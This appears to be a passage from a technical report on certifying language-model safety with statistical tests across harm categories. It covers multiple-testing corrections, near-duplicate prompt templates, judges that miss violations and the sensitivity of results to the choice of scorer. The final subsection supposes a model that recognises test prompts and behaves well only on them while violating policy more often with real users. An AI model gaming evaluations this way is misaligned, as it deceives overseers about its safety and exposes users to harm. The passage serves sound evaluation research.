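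Random errors by the judge matter if categories share them. Independent mistakes on single responses don't link the categories, but a judge whose strictness changes from one run to the next raises or lowers all the counts together. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated tests on the same online model services, a median of 2.8% of the results changed under one judge and 25% under another. These figures include random changes in the models' responses, and they don't show how much of the noise different categories have in common. (A judge that is always too lenient makes the results biased, which is a separate problem.)

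The tester can control most of these causes. Drawing separate prompts and templates for each category removes two of them, and assigning each violation to its prompt's category removes a third. The tester can also use separate judge runs with independent settings to avoid shared changes in strictness. The remaining correlation is likely to be small, although an estimate from a few violations could not confirm that.

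### Which local tests survive dependence

Some local tests keep their error rate within 5% only under certain kinds of dependence between harm categories. The table compares four local tests with equal weights. Its last column assumes four unsafe categories with continuous p-values, so it doesn't include the extra safety margin that arises because violation counts are whole numbers.

| Local test for $k$ categories | Rejects the group if | Dependence allowed | Possible error at a nominal 5% |
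|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Some p-value is at most $\alpha/k$ | Any | Up to 5% |
| Šidák | Some p-value is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/k}$ | Independent or positive | Up to 5.1% |
| Simes | For some $j$, the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $j\alpha/k$ | Independent or positive | Up to 10.4% |
| Fisher | The product of the p-values is small enough | Independent | At least 14.4% |

Weighted Bonferroni tests, and therefore Holm's procedure, need no assumption about dependence. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, call weighted Bonferroni the most common local test based on p-values. If four categories are exactly at their limits and Holm's procedure starts each at 1.25%, the chance of a false certificate is 4.9% when the results are independent and 1.25% when they always agree. Positive dependence wastes some of the error level, but it doesn't weaken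 the guarantee. (The all-must-pass rule is also valid under any dependence, since an unsafe model has to pass at least one test that it should fail.)

Šidák's test uses the exact formula for independent results. With four categories, it tests each at 1.274% instead of 1.25%, which reduces the number of clean prompts needed for a 1% limit from 437 to 435. It is also valid under positive dependence, as long as the chance that no category passes is at least the product of each category's chance of not passing. Saving two prompts is too small a gain to justify even this mild assumption.

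Fisher's test gains more because it adds up moderate evidence, but correlation can also do it more harm. If four categories always give identical p-values, the test counts the same evidence four times, and its error rate rises from 5% to 14.4%. For normally distributed results, a standard approximation suggests that even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would raise the error rate to roughly 7%. The earlier conclusion that at least three of four categories were safe, when each of the four had two violations, used Fisher's test and therefore relied on independence. If the four results had been copies of one another, the tester would have had only a single p-value of 0.061, which is too high to support the claim at the 5% level.

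### Simes tests and positive dependence

The Simes test, published in 1986, can reject a hypothesis when several p-values are fairly small. For two categories at the 5% level, it rejects the hypothesis that both are unsafe if either p-value is at most 2.5% or if both are at most 5%. The Bonferroni test uses only the first condition. *A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time* (2017) describes Gerhard Hommel's 1986 procedure, the closed test that uses the Simes test for every group of categories.

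When the results are independent and the p-values continuous, the Simes test makes exactly 5% errors if every category is at its limit. A form of positive dependence also keeps its error rate at or below 5%. Sarkar (2008), in *On the Simes inequality and its generalization*, states the condition for continuous results $X_1, \dots, X_k$ as

$$E\big[\phi(X_1,\dots,X_k)\mid X_i=x\big] \text{ is non-decreasing in } x$$

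for every $i$ and every non-decreasing function $\phi$. Roughly, a high result in one category must never make high results elsewhere less likely. Normally distributed results satisfy this if none of their correlations is negative.

The condition also fits some causes of dependence in a suite. Sarkar cites an earlier proof that the condition holds for results that share a common influence, tend to rise with it, and are independent and identically distributed once it is fixed. A judge whose strictness varies but affects every category equally could produce such results.

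The Simes test can fail when the dependence takes an unusual form. Take two unsafe categories at their limits, and suppose their p-values behave like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Simes test |
|---|---|---|
| First at most 2.5%, second above 5% | 2.5% | Rejects |
| Second at most 2.5%, first above 5% | 2.5% | Rejects |
| Both between 2.5% and 5% | 2.5% | Rejects |
| Both above 5% | 92.5% | Does not reject |

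Each p-value is at or below 5% exactly 5% of the time, as it should be, but the Simes test wrongly rejects 7.5% of the time. In *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) give the worst-case rate of wrong rejection for $k$ categories as $\alpha(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k)$, and they credit the result to Hommel. At $\alpha = 5\%$, this rate is 10.4% for four categories and 15.5% for twelve.

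This is also why trying the all-must-pass rule and then Holm's procedure could produce a 7.5% error. With two categories, that combination is the same as the closed Simes test.

Ordinary negative dependence raises the Simes test's error rate much less. Chi and colleagues prove that if small p-values occur together no more often than they would under independence, the error rate at a nominal 5% is at most about 5.6%, however many hypotheses there are. For two p-values the bound is 5.25%, and they cite an example with negatively correlated, normally distributed results where the error rate is about 5.01%. Counts from a judge that must choose a single label have this kind of negative dependence, so they can raise the test's error rate only slightly.

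### When weights stop mattering

A weighted version of the Simes test, from Benjamini and Hochberg's 1997 paper, makes weights irrelevant when every category passes separately. Within a group, the tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest and adds up the testing weights in that order. The test rejects if, for some $j$,

$$p_{(j)} \le \alpha\,\frac{w_{(1)} + \dots + w_{(j)}}{\sum_{i \in I} w_i}.$$

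For the largest p-value in the group, the numerator includes every weight, so the fraction is 1 and the condition becomes $p \le \alpha$. If all the p-values in the suite are at or below 5%, the test therefore rejects every group's hypothesis, and closed testing certifies each category individually, whatever the weights.

In the earlier example, where each of the four categories had one violation in 600 prompts, the model passed the all-must-pass rule, but Holm's procedure couldn't certify any category. The closed Simes test certifies all four because every p-value is 0.0170. It also gives a good model a better chance of earning all four certificates. If the true violation rate is 0.1% in every category and the results are independent, the model earns all four in 59% of tests, compared with 50% under Holm's procedure with equal weights.

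The gain can be larger in a suite with more categories. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category and a limit of 1%, a model with four violations in each of twelve categories would get all twelve certificates from the closed Simes test. It would get none from Holm's procedure with equal weights, which requires at least one category to have two violations or fewer before it issues any certificate.

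Another weighted Simes test divides each p-value by its weight before ordering them. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (2017) shows that this version is valid under independence and positive dependence. However, it doesn't have the same property. Suppose all four p-values are 0.04 and the weights are proportional to the severities of 1, 1, 2 and 6. After rescaling the weights to average 1, the smallest weighted p-value is $0.04/2.4 = 0.0167$, which is above its threshold of 0.0125, and the other three are also above their thresholds. The test doesn't reject the hypothesis for the full group, so the closed procedure certifies no category. Bretz and colleagues include weighted Simes tests in their graphical approach, but testers have to check which version their software uses.

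In the closed Simes test, giving a severe harm a small weight doesn't ensure that it is held to a stricter standard. Even with a tiny weight, the weapons category can pass with a p-value of 0.049 if every other category has a p-value of at most 0.05. The tester can add a separate cap, such as requiring a weapons p-value of at most 0.0083. This extra condition can only remove safety certificates, so it can't raise the chance of issuing a false one.

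In the four-category example, the closed Simes test with equal weights doesn't need its dependence assumption at all. With 600 prompts, the only possible p-values at or below 5% are 0.0024 for no violations and 0.0170 for one. The test of all four categories therefore rejects only if at least one has no violations or at least two have one. Give each category one point for no violations and half a point for one violation. Every rejection needs at least one point in total, so the chance of a wrong rejection is no more than the expected number of points. With all four categories at their limits, this is

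$$4 \times (0.0024 + \tfrac12 \times 0.0146) = 0.039.$$

The bound is smaller for the smaller groups and for categories with higher violation rates. The family-wise error rate therefore stays below 3.9% however the categories depend on each other. A similar calculation for twelve categories with 1,000 prompts each gives a bound of 9.4%, so the independence assumption still matters there. A tester can do this calculation before seeing any results and use the closed Simes test if either the bound is low enough or the suite's design makes independence credible.

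### Using a correlation that the tester knows

If the joint distribution of the p-values is known, a tester can use more of the allowed error than Bonferroni does. Xi, Glimm and colleagues (2018), in *On weighted parametric tests*, multiply every threshold in a group by the same number $c_I$. With weights that add up to 1 within the group, they choose it so that, when the categories are exactly at their limits,

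$$P\left(p_i \le c_I\, w_i(I)\,\alpha \text{ for at least one } i \in I\right) = \alpha.$$

Bonferroni's test sets the multiplier $c_I$ to 1. When results are positively correlated across harm categories, false rejections tend to occur together, so $c_I$ can be larger than 1 without pushing the error rate above $\alpha$.

One example is a drug trial that compares three doses with the same control group. Because the comparisons share a control group and all groups are the same size, the design sets the correlation between any two comparisons at 0.5. One of the group tests includes two hypotheses about the drug's effectiveness and one about its safety, and nobody knows how the safety result depends on the others. Applying the correlation only to the effectiveness hypotheses multiplies their thresholds by 1.057, while using a common multiplier for all three hypotheses multiplies every threshold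 by 1.033. The threshold for the medium dose rises from 0.0100 to 0.0106 under the first method and to 0.0103 under the second.

The gain would be modest for a safety suite as well. With four equally weighted normal test statistics and a known correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the threshold for each would rise from 1.25% to about 1.5%. A category would then need about 415 clean prompts instead of 437. One violation in 600 prompts gives a p-value of 0.0170, which would still be above the threshold.

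Assuming the wrong correlation can raise the chance of a false certificate above the intended 5%. A tester who assumes that two tests are perfectly correlated can run each at the full 5% level. If the tests are in fact independent and both categories are exactly at their limits, the chance of at least one false certificate is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$.

A tester could make a milder version of the same mistake by using the 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. That figure may accurately describe how models differ, but it isn't a correlation between the random errors of one model's tests. For two normally distributed test statistics with a correlation of 0.89, the parametric method would let the tester test each at a level of about 3.6%. If the prompts were drawn separately and the results were independent, the true error rate would be 7.0%.

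In AI testing, correlations can be known when several new models are compared with one incumbent on the same data, as when several doses are compared with one control group. When a single model is tested across harm categories, each category usually has its own prompts, so zero is the sensible value for the correlation, and the parametric test is then hardly better than Bonferroni's.

### When a category has no violations

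A tester who doesn't know the correlation might try to estimate it from the results. Pipper, Nordland and Holst (2025) do this for clinical trials in *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses*. Each patient provides data on every outcome, so they can estimate how the results vary together and build a joint normal distribution for large samples. At very strict error levels, when two effects are similarly strong and their estimates are independent, the resulting test needs about half the sample of a test based on the smallest p-value. This advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

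A safety suite rarely has suitable data for estimating the correlation between categories. If each category has its own prompts, there are no paired results to compare. Even if two categories share all 600 prompts, a good model may have only one violation in each, which is too few to estimate the correlation reliably. The estimate would be 1 if both violations came from the same response and −0.0017 if they didn't.

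The method can't compute its test statistic when a category has no violations, which is the best possible safety result. The estimated variance for that category is then zero, and so are its estimated covariances with all the others. The statistic requires inverting the matrix of these estimates, and a matrix with a row of zeros has no inverse.

The same problem affects the simplest normal approximation for a single category. With $\hat\theta$ for the observed violation rate, it uses

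$$z = \frac{L - \hat\theta}{\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}}.$$

If there are no violations, the approximate formula's denominator is zero and the evidence of safety appears infinite, even after only 20 prompts. The exact p-value for 20 clean prompts and a limit of 1% is 0.82. With a few violations, the formula can be computed but is still unreliable. With 600 prompts, it certifies a category with up to three violations at the 5% level, so a category exactly at the limit has a 15% chance of being certified. If the tester splits the 5% equally over four independent categories at their limits, the formula gives a 22% chance of at least one false certificate.

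Calculating the standard error from the limit instead of the observed rate avoids the division by zero. With no violations in 600 prompts, it gives a p-value of 0.0069, about three times the exact value of 0.0024. The approximation is too strict in this case, but it can also be too lenient. With two violations in 605 prompts, it gives 0.049, while the exact p-value is 0.059.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem. The bootstrap imitates repeated testing by drawing new samples with replacement from the observed results. If the original 600 responses contain no violations, every new sample contains none, and the bootstrap puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0%, while the exact bound is 0.50%. If the original responses contain one violation, the 95th percentile of the bootstrap samples is three violations, or 0.50%, while the exact bound is 0.79%.

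A joint bootstrap, which resamples all the categories together, can't estimate how a category without violations depends on the others, because that category's results are the same in every resample. A tester could instead simulate results with every violation rate set to its limit, but would have to assume how the categories depend on each other. Exact binomial p-values combined with Holm's procedure work even for categories without violations and require no assumption about dependence between categories, as long as the prompts within each category are independent and the labels are correct.

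### Averaging e-values

E-values are another way to combine categories without assuming anything about their dependence. An e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so by Markov's inequality its chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%.

Hartog and Lei use the weighted average of a group's e-values as the local test:

$$e_I = \sum_{i \in I} w_i(I)\, e_i, \qquad \text{reject } H_I \text{ if } e_I \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

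The weights in each group are non-negative and add up to at most 1. If every category in the group is unsafe, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their weighted sum. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

For a count of violations, one suitable e-value compares the limit with a lower rate $\theta_1$ that the tester chooses in advance:

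$$e = \left(\frac{\theta_1}{L}\right)^x \left(\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-L}\right)^{n-x}.$$

With 600 prompts, a limit of 1% and $\theta_1 = 0.1\%$, a category has an e-value of 228 for no violations, 22.6 for one and 2.2 for two. This leads to the following certificates, with equal weights throughout:

| Results | Holm | Closed Simes test | Closed test with e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | All four | All four | All four |
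| One violation in every category | None | All four | All four |
| Original example with a second weapons violation | Hate, fraud, self-harm | Hate, fraud, self-harm | Hate, fraud |

With one violation in each of the four categories, every e-value is 22.6, so every average is too, and the model gets all four certificates under any dependence between the categories. But a bad result in one category can make another lose its certificate. After a second weapons violation, the average e-value for self-harm and weapons is only 12.4, so the test can't reject the hypothesis that both are unsafe. Self-harm then loses its certificate, although its own result hasn't changed.

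The all-must-pass rule is an extreme case of the same method. Suppose each e-value is 20 if a category passes its ordinary test at the 5% level and zero if it fails. With positive weights that add up to 1, the average reaches 20 only if every category in the group passes, so the model gets either all its certificates or none. E-values that vary more gradually let some categories pass after another fails, but they are still somewhat sensitive to the worst result.

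Hartog and Lei also prove that averaging e-values is more powerful than converting each one into a p-value, $1/e$, and using weighted Bonferroni tests, because the weighted sum is at least as large as any single term in it. This comparison overstates the advantage of e-values, though, because a tester with a fixed number of prompts can usually calculate a much stronger p-value directly. For one violation and a limit of 1%, the exact binomial test needs 473 prompts to certify a category at the 5% level, compared with 587 for the e-value above.

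The loss of power can be substantial between those two numbers. With 500 prompts, a category with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 91% chance of passing the exact test, which allows one violation. The e-value test allows none, which lowers the chance to 61%. Hartog and Lei conclude that when sample sizes are fixed and powerful p-values are available, the benefit of averaging generally doesn't make up for weaker individual tests. Holm's procedure is therefore usually the better choice for a one-off test with a fixed set of prompts when the tester can't rule out dependence between categories.

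## When the score in a single category misleads

Every procedure so far, from the all-must-pass rule to Holm's, needs a valid p-value for each category. The binomial p-value is valid only if the prompts are independent draws and every label is correct. If the prompts are near-copies or the judge misses violations, unsafe categories get small p-values too often, and no method of combining categories can correct this.

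### Sixty templates in ten versions

Suppose a supplier writes 600 fraud prompts by rewording each of 60 templates in ten ways, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together. The tester has only 60 independent results. If none of the prompts produces a violation, the p-value is $0.99^{60} = 0.547$, not $0.99^{600} = 0.0024$, because a category exactly at the 1% limit would show no violations in more than half of such tests.

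A tester who still uses the formula for 600 prompts will certify that category every time it comes out clean. If all four categories in the example suite had this structure, were exactly at their limits, and were independent of one another, Holm's procedure with equal weights would issue at least one false certificate in about 96% of tests. Holm's guarantee does not hold under this kind of dependence within categories, although it allows any dependence between them.

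Near-copies are common in published benchmarks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench nearly identical at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. The problem is milder in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, which counts 162 effectively unique questions among its 200 on harm. All the redundancy comes from one of its four sources. AILuminate's suppliers could write variants of a seed prompt as long as these were not essentially the same prompt. Ghosh and colleagues add that suppliers had to submit the templates they used, so MLCommons should be able to tell which prompts belong together.

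Sampling several responses to one prompt has the same effect. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts they reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those four, the model misbehaved in about half the responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the number of bad responses could be from 5 to 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%, so a reader can't tell whether the model was above or below a 1% limit.

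### Partial dependence and the design effect

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, find that safety scores vary systematically with the wording of a request. Ten versions of a template therefore usually provide more evidence than one independent prompt but less than ten independent prompts would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the formula from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With $m$ prompts per template,

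$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between templates. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. It can be much smaller than the actual sample size even when $\rho$ is well below 1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among 20 responses to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones.

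Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the binomial formula gives only a rough p-value. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives every template its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The next table applies both methods to 60 templates in ten versions each, with a limit of 1%:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective prompts | Clean sheet, rough p-value | Clean sheet, beta-binomial | One violation, beta-binomial |
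|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Impossible |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to change every decision in the four-category example. Self-harm and weapons, with one violation each, now have p-values of 0.059, above the 0.05 threshold, so the model fails the all-must-pass rule. Hate and fraud have p-values of 0.015, above the 0.0125 threshold for the first step of Holm's procedure, so Holm's procedure certifies no categories.

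The tester usually can't estimate $\rho$ from the category that needs certifying. If there are no violations, the results don't vary between or within templates. The value has to come from tests of other models or from a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

### Counting templates instead of prompts

The standard remedy for grouped questions is a clustered standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language model evaluations. With $s_{i,c}$ for the result on prompt $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar s$ for the average result, it is

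$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one when results in the same group tend to be above or below average together. Miller found that it was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, the ratio was 1.88.

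Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, use such errors to test whether a model meets a fixed standard. They allow any dependence within a group but assume that the groups are independent. Their approximation needs many groups and, like the simple normal approximation, fails when a category has no violations.

The tester can run an exact test by counting failed templates, where a template fails if any of its versions produces a violation, and applying the binomial formula to that count. The share of templates that fail can't be lower than the violation rate, so if the test shows that the share is below 1%, the rate is below 1% too. This holds for any dependence within templates, but it requires 299 templates with no violations. The test can also make a safe model look less safe than it is. If the violation rate is 0.1% and violations occur independently, about 1% of templates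 will have at least one violation among ten versions, so the model will appear to be at the 1% limit.

The tester can avoid this by drawing a new template at random for every prompt, which makes the 600 results independent again and the original p-values correct. With an existing suite, the tester can pick one version of each template at random before the test.

Reusing templates makes sense if they take a lot of work to write and results from versions of the same template are known to be only weakly correlated. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, 43 templates in ten versions each are enough to certify a failure rate below 1% if the model fails on none of the 430 prompts. If the correlation is really 1, a category with a 1% failure rate would pass that test 65% of the time.

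### A judge that misses violations

Even with independent prompts, the tester counts only the violations that the judge recognises. If the judge misses half of them, a category at the 1% limit appears to have a rate of 0.5%. With 600 prompts, the tester then certifies it about 20% of the time, instead of 1.7%. The table assumes that the judge never flags a harmless response:

| Share of violations the judge catches | Chance of certifying a category at the 1% limit | Clean prompts needed after correction |
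|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 299 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 332 |
| 80% | 4.7% | 373 |
| 50% | 20% | 598 |
| 20% | 66% | 1,497 |

More prompts make the uncorrected test worse. With 6,000 prompts and a judge that misses half of all violations, the tester would certify the same category more than 99% of the time, because the rate of *detected* violations is below 1% and 6,000 prompts are enough to show it.

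Studies have found judges this poor. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three language models acting as judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms in every set-up. Under one prompt, one of them missed about twenty violations for each false alarm, though another judge in the study had the opposite bias. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance at assessing responses to adversarial attacks. Judges validated on ordinary harmful text may fail on these responses because attacks often distort them, making them look very different from that text.

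AILuminate's evaluator errs in the other direction by design. Ghosh and colleagues chose an ensemble that rarely labels a violating response as harmless (a low false-safe rate). They reasoned that most models have had safety training, so the evaluator must not miss the few violations that occur. As a result, it has a high false-unsafe rate and probably reports more violations than there are. This protects users but penalizes good models. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless responses, a perfect model would score about 0.5%, five times the threshold for "Excellent".

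Ghosh and colleagues expect the bias to matter much less for grades that compare a model with a reference system, because the same evaluator scores both. If the evaluator misses the same share of each system's violations, the ratio between their violation rates stays the same. False alarms can still distort that ratio. If the evaluator flags 1% of safe responses as unsafe, true violation rates of 0.5% and 2% become about 1.5% and 3%, so a model with a quarter of the reference system's violations appears to have half as many. When a grade depends on a fixed limit instead, there is no reference score to offset either kind of error.

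If a judge clearly fails on one kind of material, the tester can leave those results out. Maple and colleagues dropped one category of attack from the analysis in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark after finding a limitation in the evaluator. Doing the same in a safety suite would leave the affected category uncertified.

### Correcting the limit for judge error

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can change the limit to match. Feng and colleagues do this with two numbers: $s$, the share of violations that the judge flags, and $f$, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. A category at the limit $L$ then has a flagged rate of

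$$L' = f + (s-f)L,$$

and the tester compares the judge's results with $L'$. For a judge that catches half of all violations and raises no false alarms, $L'$ is 0.5%. Six hundred clean prompts then have a p-value of 0.049, so hate and fraud would still pass if tested alone, but Holm's procedure would certify none of the four categories.

In practice, the tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from responses that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for this uncertainty. With $n_J$ responses labelled by the judge, and a human-labelled set of $n_1$ violations and $n_0$ harmless responses, they certify the model if the flagged rate is below

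$$c = \hat L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat L'(1-\hat L')}{n_J} + \frac{L^2\,\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-L)^2\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_0}}.$$

The three terms under the root are the variance of the judge's count and the variances that come from estimating $s$ and $f$.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses. The false certification rate stayed at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, the method certified safe models more often than a test that used the human labels alone, but with a poor judge it did worse. It was always less powerful than an ideal version with known error rates, a difference they call the "oracle gap". Other methods that treat the judge as a black box were often more powerful, though they give less information about how the judge errs.

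The method assumes that both sets of responses are independent draws from the same source, and that the human labels are correct. Its guarantee is also approximate, because the error probability is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the three sample sizes grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they must be for a model to be certified safe on a severe harm. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, far above the 1% in the example suite.

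False alarms matter much more when the limit on the violation rate is low. Under the paper's large-sample condition, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses easily improves on human labels alone when the limit is 25% and the true violation rate is 20%. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the same judge is worse than using only the human labels. To be worth using, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of harmless responses.

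Estimating $s$ is also difficult when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 responses from a model with a 0.5% violation rate contains about five violations. If the judge catches all five, the formula treats $s$ as 100% with no uncertainty, although its true value could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

Feng and colleagues suggest exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases. One simple version splits the 5% error level, using 1% for a lower bound on $s$ and 4% for the test. If the judge catches all of 100 known violations, $s$ is at least 95.5% with 99% confidence. This lowers the limit on flagged responses from 1% to 0.955%, so the tester needs 336 clean prompts instead of 299. The total risk of a false certification is at most 5%, because it requires either the bound or the test to be wrong. The tester can ignore false alarms, since they only make certification harder.

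A safe model doesn't produce the hundred violations needed. A tester may want to borrow them from a less safe model, but the judge may be better at recognising that model's violations. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. In simulations, correcting a comparison with error rates borrowed from the wrong model could be worse than not correcting it. The study covered exam answers, not harmful responses, but testers still need to check that a judge's error rates are similar on both models before reusing them for a safety certificate.

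Another common correction estimates the true violation rate directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With $\hat p$ for the share of responses that the judge flags, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - f}{s-f}.$$

This is the same relation as the corrected limit, solved for the true rate. But if the judge flags nothing and never raises false alarms, the estimate is zero however many violations it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. That is too pessimistic if the tester knows a minimum for $s$. If the judge catches at least 20% of violations, 600 clean prompts still show that the true rate is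 below about 2.5%. This bound is much weaker than the 0.50% a perfect judge would give, and too weak for a 1% limit.

### Why no weighting can remove a shared bias

A suite normally uses the same judge for every category, so a lenient judge makes all the p-values too small at once. Suppose the judge misses half of all violations, and the four categories are independent and each at its limit. Holm's procedure with equal weights then issues at least one false certificate in 18% of tests, compared with about 1% when the judge is perfect.

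Giving a severe category a smaller share of the error level doesn't solve this. The strictest cap discussed earlier was meant to keep the chance of falsely certifying the weapons category below 0.31%. With this judge, a weapons category at its limit produces no detected violations in 4.9% of tests, and each of those tests leads to a certificate if the other categories pass.

A stricter correction for multiple tests can't remove the bias either, because such corrections limit how often chance produces a false certificate, and this error isn't due to chance. The bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 6,000 prompts, a category at the 1% limit would produce about 60 violations, but typically only 30 would be detected. A count of 30 gives a p-value of roughly 0.00001, low enough to pass even if the tester divided the 5% among a thousand categories.

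Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent judges. Changing the prompt or the randomness of their answers made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. AILuminate's ensemble may have the same weakness, but MLCommons keeps its composition secret so that developers can't copy it to filter their models' responses.

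The bias can also differ between categories. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, reports disagreement between judges and reference labels separately for each category and finds no judge that is best on every measure. A tester should therefore estimate $s$ for each category, starting with the most severe. An average over all categories could hide that the judge rarely recognises usable weapons instructions.

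### What a category's name covers

A category's score can measure something other than the harm in its name, even when the prompts are independent and the labels are consistent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that take their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. They separated each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. They then tested 13 open-source models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between scorers could not come from random variation in the answers.

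The choice of scorer affected the unsafe rate more than the choice of prompts. The rate's median standard deviation was 0.155 when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed only the scorer, and 0.099 when they changed only the prompts. Scorers caused more variation for only eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive. Still, both figures are far larger than a limit of 0.01.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts nearly any answer as unsafe, was the most extreme. It rated 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. A certificate claiming that a model's violation rate is below 1% therefore means little unless it also names the scorer.

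Smaller changes to a scorer matter too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model the same and tried twelve versions of its instructions. The harmful rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewordings that were meant to be equivalent. If a developer can choose the wording after seeing the results, the test's error level no longer limits the chance of a false declaration of safety.

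Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether benchmarks agree about particular harms. For each category, they calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models in that category and in its other categories. If the name of a category describes a real and distinct trait, the first correlation should be higher. It was higher in four of ten categories, which included the first two in this selection:

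| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

In the last three categories, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm. Many of the prompts that scorers disagreed about were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. In the example suite, therefore, a certificate for hate is likely to carry over to other benchmarks much less well than one for fraud. A bank could reasonably expect a model that did well on one benchmark's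 fraud prompts to do comparatively well on another's.

Even for fraud, the evidence is limited. The correlations come from 13 models, and the benchmarks may use the same category label for different prompts. The margin of 0.029 is also small, so the correlation on fraud may mostly reflect which models are safer in general. Above all, ranks don't show whether a model is under a limit. Two benchmarks can rank all 13 models identically on fraud while one puts every model below 1% and the other puts every model above it.

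A model can also have a low violation rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues found models that were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood what the user wanted. A certificate for such a model can be correct for the version tested but gives little reason to expect a more capable successor to be safe too.

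AILuminate records each violation under its prompt's category, so a certificate for the hate category would cover only the model's responses to prompts about hate. The model could give hateful responses more often to other prompts.

### A model that recognises the test

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Suppose it detects 90% of the test prompts and never breaks the policy on those, but has a violation rate of 5% on the rest. Its violation rate in the test is 0.5%, so it passes with 600 prompts about 20% of the time, as would a category at the 1% limit whose judge misses half of all violations. With 6,000 prompts, it would pass almost every time, but users whose requests don't look like a test would still face the 5% rate.

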